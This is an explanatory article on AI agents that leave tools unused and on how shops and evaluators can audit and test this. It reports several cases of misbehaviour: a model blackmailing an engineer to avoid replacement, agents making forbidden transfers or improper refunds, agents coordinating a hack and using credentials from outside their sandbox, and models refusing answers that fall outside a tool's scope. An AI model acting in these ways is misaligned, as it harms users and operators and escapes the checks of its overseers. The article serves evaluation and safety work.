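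An agent may become more likely to misuse one option when it loses a better one. The technology site Notebookcheck describes a test in which Opus 4 faced replacement and had learned of an engineer's affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer halted the upgrade. Opus 4 normally preferred ethical routes, such as appealing to management, and turned to blackmail when the testers had removed those alternatives. This is only loosely comparable to leaving a tool out of the instructions, because the testers changed what was possible in the scenario rather than what the instructions mentioned.

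### The same tools with different requests

A user's wording can have a large effect too. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. The researchers wrote five kinds of requests, 50 of each, all meant to look like ordinary business. They ran every request with no tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden transfers go through, and with one that blocked them.

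These are the shares of runs with a tool in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Appeal to an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| High-stakes emergency | 12% | 18% |

The tool and the rules were the same in every row. A bank that tested Mistral only on plain requests would have found no violations, but could then have seen them in three-quarters of runs once customers described transfers as internal adjustments. The effects are also hard to predict. Llama broke the rules far less often in emergencies than when it received a plain request, although emergencies might seem most likely to cause violations.

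Yu and colleagues conclude instead that having tools is itself a primary cause of unsafe behaviour. They report perfect compliance without tools and violation rates of up to 85% with them. But a model with no transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so the experiment's design guarantees zero violations without tools. It is fairer to compare the violations with tools to the advice the models wrote without them. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, so its contrast with and without tools is striking. Mistral gave such advice in 18% of emergencies, the same as its violation rate with tools, which contradicts the claim of perfect compliance.

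Llama's results on the arithmetic requests are also puzzling. It attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the software blocked them, but completed them in only 41% of cases when it didn't. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to blocking, but the software blocked nothing in the set-up with the lower figure. They also say that the models received the same information in both set-ups and ran with no randomness, so the first attempts should have matched. Until someone explains this mismatch, the exact percentages may be unreliable.

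The experiment compares agents that have a tool with agents that don't. It doesn't vary whether the instructions mention a tool the agent has. Still, these models often broke a written rule, so leaving refunds out of the shop's instructions is unlikely to restrain them more reliably. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such rules better. But without a transfer tool, neither model could have made a transfer, whatever it was told.

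### Access that nobody offered

Some recent agents have even used access that nobody meant them to have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests that left gaps in the agent's *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

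The unmentioned refund tool is a different case. The shop connected `issue_refund` and permitted the agent to call it. An agent that calls it is using access it was given, and an owner who didn't want refunds should have withdrawn the permission. An agent that breaks into another company's systems, or uses a credential from outside its sandbox, is crossing a boundary the operator meant to enforce.

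An operator can find an unmentioned tool by reading the harness's configuration and then decide whether to remove it. Unintended access may not appear on any list, so the operator has to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and watch what the agent does.

The undocumented refund program on the shop's machine falls between the two. Staff put the program and its key there for their own use, and nobody decided whether the agent was allowed to run it. If the agent runs the program to help a customer, it may reasonably have assumed that it could because no rule forbade it, while the owner assumed that leaving the program out of the instructions made it off limits. The owner could prevent this misunderstanding with a written rule, and could also take away the agent's access by moving the key somewhere the agent can't read.

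### Protective tools that nobody mentions

Leaving a tool out of the instructions can also keep an agent from preventing harm. Suppose a customer writes that a new kettle gives electric shocks, and the shop's agent has an `alert_safety_team` tool that its instructions never mention. The agent may apologise and send a replacement from the same faulty batch.

Leaving `alert_safety_team` out of the instructions is likely to restrain the agent more than anyone would want. A fraudster has a strong reason to find the words that trigger a refund, but the customer with the dangerous kettle has never heard of the safety tool and won't ask for it.

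Clear rules and protective tools can help restrain an agent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that simple measures reduced how often Claude models reached outside weakened sandboxes by up to 96%. Their measures included describing the sandbox's rules and giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses.

The most detailed evidence on how presentation affects the use of a protective tool comes from tools for leaving a conversation. Anthropic gives one to some Claude models as a precaution, in case their welfare matters morally. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three ways for models to leave. They could call a tool, write a particular string of text, or answer a question, inserted after a reply, about whether they wanted to leave.

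Three open models continued real conversations between people and earlier chatbots. They chose to leave between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the exit. Ensign and colleagues think the rates in real use would be lower, between about 0.06% and 7%. Models left up to four times as often when the earlier replies came from a different model. About 22% of the exits that Qwen2.5-7B chose when asked about leaving were mistakes. For example, after a request to translate something, the model might treat the question about leaving as more text to translate.

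When the option to leave is offered as a tool, its description stays at the start of the context, so a model that handles long conversations poorly may overlook it later. Repeating the offer as a question avoids this problem, but the order of the answers can affect the choice. On 59 neutral requests, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B chose to leave 59% of the time when that option came first and 11% when it came second. This is an extreme case, because that model chose to leave unusually often.

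Ensign and colleagues also reworded each offer, such as by replacing "switch to a new interaction" with "end this chat". Rewording tended to change how often models left but not the kinds of request they left. Replacing the tool with a question did change which requests they left. When the researchers moved the question into the system prompt, the model's choices didn't match its choices under any of the three original methods. So it is hard to say which method, if any, shows what a model would really prefer.

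Suppose a model leaves 0.6% of conversations. The rate is the product of two chances:

P(leaves) = P(considers leaving) × P(leaves, if it considers it).

The record of calls would look the same whether the model considers leaving every time and nearly always decides to stay, or considers leaving in only 2% of conversations and leaves in 30% of those. If the instructions never mention the exit, the model may almost never consider leaving, and the record then contains almost no information about how often it would leave if it did consider it. Asking directly makes the model consider leaving more often, but a question about whether it has felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" may also influence the answer.

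Instructions that mention the exit can still keep an agent from using it often. Claude Opus 4's instructions allowed it to leave a conversation only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation, and never when a user might be at risk of self-harm. If Opus 4 rarely left, it may have been following those rules. Ensign and colleagues suspect that the "last resort" condition rules out some cases in which leaving would be justified.

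Calls to an exit tool can be misleading too. The researchers stated in the tool's description that calling it wouldn't affect the current conversation, but Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called it 5 to 15 times, saw that nothing happened, and then answered the user. When given a tool that only produced random words, the same model used it to avoid answering directly. Still, calls are more informative than their absence. Anthropic reports in its system card that when Claude could end conversations, it did so in patterns that matched the preferences it showed in other tests.

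Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for tools that bring in a person, which matter more to most operators. An agent has a clearer reason to report a dangerous kettle than to leave a conversation, so it may need less prompting to use such a tool. But if the shop's agent has never called `alert_safety_team`, the owner can't conclude that it read each complaint and judged the kettles safe.

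## How can testers and operators detect tools that go unused?

An agent that never calls a tool produces no error message, so testers have to look for missing calls. This takes five steps: listing the working tools, comparing that list with the prompt, counting the calls to each tool, finding tasks where an uncalled tool would have helped, and rerunning those tasks with only the prompt's mention of the tool changed.

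### The audit, step by step

Suppose the shop audits 1,000 of its support agent's conversations and gets these invented results:

| Tool | Does a correct call work? | Declared | Mentioned | Conversations with a call | Conversations where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 840 | 850 |
| `open_ticket` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 310 | 250 |
| `issue_refund` | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 60 |
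| `track_parcel` | No, its credential has expired | Yes | Yes | 95 | 90 |
| `alert_safety_team` | Yes | No | No | 0 | 2 |

To find out which tools are provisioned, someone at the shop should make one correct call to each tool with the agent's own credentials, because a configuration file shows only what somebody meant to connect. In the shop's case, the test call shows that the credential for `track_parcel` has expired. If the agent has a shell, the list of what is provisioned should also include the programs and keys the agent can reach through it.

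The shop should then compare this list with the full prompt the harness sends, not with the template in its own files. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions often come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent received. In this audit, the captured prompt has no definition of `alert_safety_team`. The same check would expose an empty tool list like the one in Abanes's log.

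The shop should keep separate counts of calls that succeeded, calls that returned an error and calls that the harness blocked. The agent tried to use `track_parcel` in 95 conversations, so the problem with that tool isn't that the agent overlooks it. The shop should also group shell commands by program.

To interpret the two zeros in the table, someone has to judge how often the agent needed each tool. That person should read the customer's request without the agent's reply, because the reply can look adequate even when it isn't. The sample should also include conversations that ended well, because an agent can sometimes reach a good outcome without the tool, though less efficiently. In the table, the agent opened 60 more tickets than it should have, which matches the 60 missing refunds.

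A language model can help with the reading, but people need to check its judgements. Kirgis and colleagues had two models look for faulty tasks in a benchmark of 50 tasks, 25 of which people judged to be faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the faulty tasks and 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty tasks and 9 sound ones. Suppose a model over-flags in a similar way, marking 90 conversations as deserving a refund when only 60 do. If the agent paid refunds in 45 of those 60, it would appear to have used its refund tool in 50% of the cases that called for it, when the true figure is 75%.

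For rare cases such as dangerous kettles, it is better to flag too many than too few, because people can quickly discard false alarms but nobody will look again at a case the model missed. Kirgis and colleagues give the same advice for rare incidents such as an agent deleting a database.

Finally, the shop reruns the 60 requests, sometimes with the current prompt and sometimes with one added sentence about refunds. It needs fresh runs with the current prompt because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The model version, tool descriptions and all other settings should stay the same. If the added sentence also supplies a fact that the call requires, such as an order prefix, the shop should also test a sentence that only mentions refunds, to learn whether the agent needed the reminder or the fact. The test should include complaints that don't deserve a refund, because the added sentence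 is no improvement if it causes many more wrong refunds than correct ones.

The shop can reuse only the customer's first message exactly, because the later messages answered replies that the agent may not give again. To continue the conversation, the shop needs a simulated customer. Otherwise, it can score only the agent's first action.

A small rerun can be enough to detect a large effect. If the agent's choice changes on just six requests, each time from no refund to a refund, chance alone would make all six changes go the same way only about 3% of the time. Without the rerun, the shop would know only that the missing refunds occurred alongside a prompt that didn't mention the refund tool. Kirgis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs unless an experiment backs them up.

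### Testing with the real prompt and permissions

Testers should run the agent with the same permissions, prompt and trigger it has in production. Only such a run showed Saxton that the agents lacked permission to use the new search tool.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar but more general advice. The network brings together government bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It asks evaluators to reflect the conditions of real use as far as is practical, including the prompt format and the style of interaction. It also asks them to record which company serves the model, since providers can offer the same model with different context lengths or with faults in how they format its prompts.

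The shop can't pay out real money in a test, but it can connect `issue_refund` to a dummy account and leave everything on the agent's side unchanged. A test version of the agent with broader permissions would be easier to set up, but testing it wouldn't reveal permissions that the real agent lacks.

Even in a faithful copy of the shop's setup, the agent may not behave as it does with real customers. The International Network warns that models may act differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model can notice such a cue without mentioning it. Fifty complaints in a row about cracked kettles might be such a cue. Mixing the test complaints with ordinary requests should help, and the shop can check the results against real conversations afterwards.

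### Two conditions that locate the failure

If the added sentence doesn't get the refunds paid, or the shop wants to know why it worked, testing two more conditions can narrow down the cause.

In one test condition, the tester puts the tool's result directly into the prompt. The agent no longer has to choose the tool, write a valid call or depend on the connection, so any remaining failure comes from how it uses the result or from the rest of the task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this condition in their molecule tests.

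A tester can also force the agent to call the tool once. This tests the agent's inputs, whether the tool runs, and how the agent uses the result, but not whether the agent would choose to call the tool on its own.

| Ordinary run | One call forced | Result supplied | Where the problem probably lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent doesn't choose the tool |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The call has bad inputs, or the tool doesn't run |
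| Fails | Fails | Fails | The agent misuses the result, or can't do the rest of the task |

With enough runs, a tester can also estimate how much each stage loses. If the agent can succeed only through the tool, then

P(chosen) ≈ P(success in ordinary runs) / P(success with a forced call), and

P(valid and executed) ≈ P(success with a forced call) / P(success with the result supplied).

Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent succeeds in 12% of ordinary runs, 80% of runs with a forced call and 95% of runs with the result supplied. These figures imply that it chooses the tool about 15% of the time (12/80) and that about 84% of its calls are valid and go through (80/95), so most failures occur because the agent doesn't choose the tool. The estimate assumes that forced calls succeed as often as unforced ones, which may be wrong if the agent chooses the tool only in easy cases.

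If a tool acts on the world, as a refund tool does and a calculator doesn't, supplying its result tests only the last stage. A supplied confirmation that a refund went through tests whether the agent reports it correctly, but it doesn't pay anybody. The tester has to check the dummy account to see whether the earlier stages worked.

If a model doesn't allow forced calls, a tester can instead return any answer that doesn't include a tool call and have the agent try again, although it may still not make one. If the interface can require a call without specifying the tool, the tester can compare the agent's behavior with and without that requirement. If the agent picks `issue_refund` when a call is required, it connects the complaint with the right tool but tends not to call one otherwise. If it picks `open_ticket`, it prefers the wrong tool.

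### What zero calls can show

If an agent calls a tool in a share c of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no calls at all in n runs is (1 − c)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the call rate is the value of c that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05, so c = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Runs with no calls | Exact upper limit on the call rate | 3/n |
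|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

An agent that issues no refunds in thirty runs could still have a call rate of about 10%, or 100 refunds in 1,000 similar conversations. The shop can't conclude from those runs that its agent never issues refunds.

To measure how often the agent neglects the tool, a tester should count in n only the runs where the tool would have helped. If only 6 of the 30 customers were owed a refund, the upper limit for those cases is 39%.

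Repeating the same few tasks helps less than it seems to. Suppose the 30 runs are ten attempts at each of three complaints, and the agent either always or never issues a refund for a given complaint. The tester then has only three observations, and the limit is 63%.

An audit that covers many tools also needs wider limits. If 20 tools have no calls, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold at once should replace 0.05 with 0.05/20, which roughly doubles each limit to 6/n.

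These limits hold only for the instructions, model and kind of task tested, so n resets to zero when somebody edits the system prompt.

### What final scores hide

Most agent benchmarks report only whether each task passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers also need the logs, which record everything the agent received, did and submitted, and how the grader scored it. A final score can misstate what the agent can do, fail to predict how useful it will be at work, or hide a harmful action on the way to a correct answer.

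Researchers at Transluce, a research organisation that builds software for reading logs, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the standard set-up. Errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Testers who looked only at the pass rate would attribute both kinds of failure to the model.

Kirgis and colleagues' main case study is the airline part of τ-Bench, a test of customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings, and it must follow the airline's policy. They examined the logs of 13 models on its 50 tasks and concluded that 25 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had an error in the database,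 a tool or the grading. In one of the last eight, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed only the price.

They then measured how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. The average rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies a rate of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers started by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises any average. The manual check makes it unlikely that these were just hard tasks, and an earlier review by researchers at Amazon agreed with theirs on 41 of the 50. But the doubling depends on people's judgments about what counted as a fault. It also isn't evidence about neglected tools, since the agents lost marks here because the tasks were faulty.

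In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A shop operator who added refunds to the prompt and then watched only the pass rate could miss a problem like this.

Testers need complete logs to detect an unused tool. If the logs contain only the agent's actions, a tester can't tell whether the agent ignored a tool or never received its definition. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends settling the purpose of the analysis first, and it sets out the full context of its own evaluation to help interpret the logs. In its example, agents attempted 40 security challenges with a shell and a Python interpreter inside Kali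 Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hundreds of security programs. Counting calls to the two declared tools would hardly show which of those programs the agents left unused.

Testers can rarely read every transcript. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), Wynne and Ududec had 6,390 transcripts from nine models, many of them more than 10,000 words long. Their agent had five tools, including a shell and programs for taking apart compiled software. Kirgis and colleagues report that this work uncovered refusals that had lowered the estimates of the models' abilities. Some refusals were explicit, while in others the model just stopped engaging with the task. A table of tool calls would not distinguish the second kind from a model not knowing what its tools were for.

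### Protocols for elicitation

A tester who tries several descriptions of a tool and reports the best result may have found only wording that suits the test tasks. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments, a checklist from the institute's Science of Evaluations team, addresses this and other common mistakes.

The first aim is scientific rigour. Researchers establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the data they use for development. To share what they learn, they report results in consistent formats and include failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The last aim, which AISI calls craftsmanship, covers fixing egregious failures, making sure the agent uses external tools appropriately, and trying prompting techniques that could plausibly improve performance. AISI treats some of these practices as evolving norms, which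 seems right because nobody has a general standard for how often an agent should call a tool.

The International Network adds a more specific rule to the protocol for dividing the tasks. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks is for reading closely and trying things out. A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, is for comparing prompts and settings. The remaining 20% to 30% stay untouched until the final measurement. The network calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. With 200 complaints, the shop might use 5 to explore, 150 to compare descriptions of the refund tool and 45 for the final test. If the agent made no refund calls in those 45, its true call rate could still be almost 7%.

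The network's guidance formally excludes tests of agents, which raise extra questions about harnesses and sandboxes, but it states that many of its practices still apply.

METR's 2024 guidelines go further into what to do with each failure. The tester first gives the agent basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best harness available. The tester then runs the agent on a development set of tasks and fixes the main causes of failure until none is left or the five most important are gone. The agent attempts the test set only after these fixes.

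At that stage, METR treats failures differently according to how fixable they are. The tester fixes the cause of a spurious failure and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. Real failures that remain after the tester's work on the development set still count as failures. The tester may correct tradeoffs during the test, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them beforehand and accept what remains.

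METR also lists signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. By these signs, if an agent ignores its refund tool in all 60 suitable conversations, the failure is spurious, and the tester should fix it before drawing any conclusion about the agent's ability. If the agent uses the tool for kettles but forgets it for toasters, the failure is closer to a tradeoff.

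A low success rate on easy tasks also points to a problem with the elicitation as a whole. So does a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the fixes work only on the tasks used to develop them. METR asks the tester to read every test run that fell short of the best score, write down why it failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

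METR published the guidelines in the GPT-4 era, before it had run a full evaluation with this method. More recently, it has also checked its elicitation by comparing its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex.

### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance on benchmark testing is AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover setting the aims of an evaluation, running it and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. In July, the International Network was still citing the initial draft and referred testers of agents to it for advice on harnesses and sandboxes. The draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation.

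NIST has since opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. It concerns *uplift*, the extent to which AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

The EU's text is more demanding but applies to far fewer organisations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice, published in July 2025, for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and will "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". At a minimum, they must match what likely misusers could get out of the model. They must also match the context in which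 they expect people to use it, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

The chapter also recommends enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. It recommends giving evaluators relevant information, such as the system prompt, and suggests allowing them at least 20 business days in most cases.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's page, updated in July 2026, still presents the code as a way to help companies comply.

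The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about their testing. For example, it lists flexible limits on the amount of text in cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flexible limits give a model more room to work, but they wouldn't reveal that a tool is missing from the prompt.

Testers who give an agent tools equivalent to those it has in deployment still have to decide whether the prompt should mention them. If the companies that deploy a model usually leave a tool out of their instructions, a test that matches their use would leave it out too, while a test meant to minimise under-elicitation would explain it fully. A developer can satisfy both aims by running the same tasks with both prompts and publishing the results separately. The results without the explanation estimate what the agent will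 do in ordinary use, and those with it come closer to what the model can do.

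## Should an unused tool be described, shown on demand or removed?

Describing every unused tool in the prompt can do harm, because a tool that an agent doesn't need can stop it from answering questions it could otherwise answer. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models general-knowledge questions. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tools, but 63.5% when they had a tool on a related subject that couldn't answer the question.

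Developers can describe an unused tool in the prompt, let the agent load it when a task calls for it, or remove it, but each option has drawbacks.

### How an unneeded tool costs answers

Paturi and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool per subject. In the weather pairs, one question required the tool, such as what the current weather is in Paris, and the other didn't, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The models answered the second kind both with and without the tool, with no instruction to use or avoid it.

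| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, with the unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Correct, with the tool and an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
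| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Llama often called the tool pointlessly, but Flash-Lite lost most of its answers without calling any tool. It correctly named the anemometer when it had no tool, but when given the weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. The losses tended to be largest when the tool and the question were most alike, such as when a model with a tool for definite integrals had to find an indefinite integral. In the shop, an agent with a parcel-tracking tool might decline to explain how standard delivery works.

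The added instruction in the last column said that tools were optional and didn't limit the questions a model could answer. It raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%, but gpt-oss-20b called a tool on only 72% of the questions that required one, down from 94%. Paturi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, though across the six models, correct answers to questions that required a tool rose from about 80% to 88%, mainly because Llama improved from 35% to 87%.

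All six models are now old, and two showed barely any drop. Each question ran once per condition, with a single tool and a Gemini model as the grader. The largest drops are far too big to be noise, but a current model might behave like Grok or like Flash-Lite. The shop can find out which by asking its agent the same ordinary questions with and without the tool.

Extra tools can also slow an agent down. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), which compares three systems for browsing the web, reports that adding tools generally raised the amount of text they processed, and that the system with a very large tool library also took more steps per task.

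### Calls to tools that aren't there

Removing a tool doesn't guarantee that a model will admit it can't do the job. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied *tool hallucination*, in which a model makes up a tool or uses one that doesn't fit. They wrote requests that each required a specific tool, covering 296 tools in all, and then withheld that tool. In one set, the model had no tools and the request named the missing one. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

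| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then use tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step accounts for most of the increase. But the version trained without reasoning also learned much less. Its score on the tool-use task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version that reasoned, so some of the difference in their rates may reflect how much the training changed each model.

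Qwen3-32B rarely invented tools when it had none, but it went wrong in about half of the cases where it had an irrelevant tool. The comparison is rough because the requests were worded differently in the two sets, but it suggests that leaving an unused tool in the list can lead to more errors than giving the model no tools.

When the model trained to reason had no tools, it tried to use one 90.2% of the time, and still did so 87.5% of the time after being told not to use tools it hadn't been given. Further training on pairs of honest and made-up replies lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the model's tool-use score from 0.45 to 0.34.

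If the shop removes `issue_refund`, it should delete old references to the tool and tell the agent how to handle refund requests instead, such as by opening a ticket. The harness can reject a call to a missing tool, but it might not detect when the agent falsely tells a customer that a refund was issued.

Too little documentation can produce a similar error with tools that do exist. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, agents without documentation for their command-line tools made over a thousand errors by inventing commands.

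An agent may also use another tool in place of one that was removed. In *SHarP* (2026), researchers disabled parts of OpenHands, a harness for coding agents. The agent used the browser more when it had no web search, and used the terminal much more when it had none of its three web tools. If the shop removes a tool to prevent an action, it has to check that no remaining tool can perform that action.

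### Why the right tool may be useless on its own

A shortened tool list also has to include the tools that its other tools depend on. Yan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *The Menu Is an Execution Prior*, call the short, ordered list that an agent receives its *menu*. In their example, a customer gives an order number and asks for a receipt by email. The tool that sends receipts matches the request best, but it needs a receipt and an email address, so the agent first has to look up the order, create the receipt and find the address.

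If the menu includes only the tools that most closely match the request, it may leave out the address tool, because the request doesn't mention addresses. The agent then has the correct final tool but not the address that tool needs. A support agent could ask the customer for the address, but an agent running an automated job may have nobody to ask.

This gets worse as tasks get longer. If a menu includes each required tool with probability r, and the inclusions are independent, it includes all k of them with probability

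P(complete chain) = r^k.

At r = 0.9, a three-tool chain is complete about 73% of the time and a seven-tool chain only 48%.

Yan and colleagues built menus from three kinds of evidence: whether a tool can run on the information already in the request, how much of a later tool's input an earlier tool produces, and which tool usually came first in past successful runs. They score the last of these as

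ρ(A, B) = log[(times A came before B + 1) / (times B came before A + 1)].

If looking up the order came before sending the receipt in 19 past runs and never after it, the score is log 20, or about 3. If each came first equally often, the score is zero. The system chooses 32 tools that together cover a complete route from the request to the result, then places the tools that produce inputs ahead of the tools that use them.

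They tested the menus on 304 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 programming interfaces. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, attempted every task with 32 tools and at most eight calls.

| Menu of 32 tools | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own menu | 73.7% |
| The same tools, reordered by dependency | 77.3% |
| Tools chosen and ordered by dependency | 89.8% |

Most of the gain required changing which tools were on the menu. With the new menus, the agent solved 50 tasks it had failed with the benchmark's menus, and failed one it had solved. In 27 of the 50, the benchmark's menu had lacked part of the chain. The new 32-tool menus contained the complete chain for 70.4% of tasks, slightly more than the benchmark's own list did with 128 tools.

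But more tasks counted as solved than had complete chains, so at least 19% of the tasks counted as solved without one. Some of these probably had another solution, and the grader may also have been lenient. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the new menus succeeded on 70% of 50 harder tasks, against 54% for the best rival method. With GPT-5.5 grading the same runs, the figures were 34% and 30%, a difference of two tasks. The menus probably help, but the measured gain depends heavily on the grader.

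### Loading tools on demand

With *tool search*, the operator doesn't have to choose in advance every tool the model will see. The operator supplies all the definitions but marks most as deferred. At the start, the model receives full definitions for a few core tools and for a tool that searches the rest.

Suppose a customer of the shop needs a customs form. The agent has no suitable tool loaded, so it searches for "customs form". The search system compares those words with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools, either by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The harness adds the full definitions of the closest matches to the conversation, and the agent can then call one of them normally. According to *Tool search*, GitHub's documentation of the feature in its command-line coding agent, a loaded tool stays available for the rest of the conversation.

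*Progressive disclosure* is the usual name for the same idea applied to skills, which agents see only as labels until they open them.

Designs differ in what the model can see before it searches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes giving the model a lightweight list of the available tools. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the model initially sees nothing about deferred tools, so Anthropic recommends adding a line to the system prompt that says what kinds of tools the model can search for. Without that line, deferring a tool is almost the same as not declaring it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that the Hermes agent uses tool search only when the definitions of outside tools would fill more than 10% of the model's context.

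The developers' own measurements mostly favour tool search:

| Test | Change in text processed | Change in results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | About 85% less in a typical set-up | 49% to 74% accuracy |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 85% less in a typical set-up | 79.5% to 88.1% accuracy |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4, 250 tasks | 47% less | Same accuracy |

Savings in ordinary use are smaller. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports experiments on users of GitHub's coding assistant. Tool search cut the text processed for the median user by about 18% with Anthropic's models and by 9% to 11% with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Replies also began slightly sooner.

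These comparisons set tool search against loading every tool. Tool search looks worse when compared with a short list that already contains the right tools. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) normally gave agents the tools a task required along with some distractors, and even the best models solved only about half of the tasks. When they hid the same tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 percentage points.

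For a deferred tool, the first factor in the refund calculation, P(chosen), breaks into three:

P(chosen) = P(agent searches) × P(search finds the tool, if it searches) × P(agent picks it, if found).

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave agents access to 511 tools through a simple keyword search. It measured the share of expected tools they found, which reflects the first two factors together, and the share they called, which reflects all three. The three strongest models found 87–88% of the expected tools and called 81–83%, so they used more than nine in ten of those they found. A weaker model, GLM 4.6V, found only 70%. These figures don't separate tools that the search missed from tools that the agent never searched for.

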